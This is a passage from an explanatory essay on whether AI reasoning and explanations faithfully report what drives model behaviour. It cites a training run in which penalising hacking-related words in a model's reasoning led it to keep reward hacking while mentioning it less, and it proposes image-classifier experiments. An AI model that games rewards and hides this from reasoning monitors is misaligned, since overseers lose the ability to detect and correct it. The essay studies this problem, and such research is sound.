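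In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while hacking-associated features became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was responsible.

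If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted words related to hacking would have seen a large improvement.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it to produce any released model. The result shows how a developer could spoil a useful source of information. Suppose a classifier writes "the ground is sand" before answering "camel", and the developer penalises every explanation that mentions the ground. The classifier could lower the penalty as much by not mentioning the sand as by not using it. The result does not count against training on accurate reports, because Guo and colleagues rewarded a correct answer about the hint whether or not the hint had mattered.

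### The missing experiment on pictures

All these methods were developed for text. No one appears to have published an experiment on training an image classifier, or a vision-language model used as one, to report its reliance on the background.

The closest work, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), describes a way to test a model's explanation of its answer about a picture by editing the picture. The procedure changes the visual evidence the model cites, checks that the edit worked, and then tests whether the model's answer and explanation respond consistently. The edited pictures can also be used for training, and after such training the model's attention seemed to concentrate more on the edited evidence.

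This procedure can expose a false reason without finding the true one. If a model answers "camel" because of the sand but its explanation cites the hump, removing the hump will leave the answer unchanged, which shows that the hump was not decisive. The test won't identify the sand as the cause, because it edits only what the explanation mentions.

Researchers already have the materials for a direct experiment. They can paste the same bird onto land and water backgrounds, record whether a vision-language model changes its answer, and train the model to predict the change. To learn whether the model could report a cue that nobody suspected, they would then have to test it on cues left out of that training, such as a watermark or a blurred background, using an open question that doesn't mention them.
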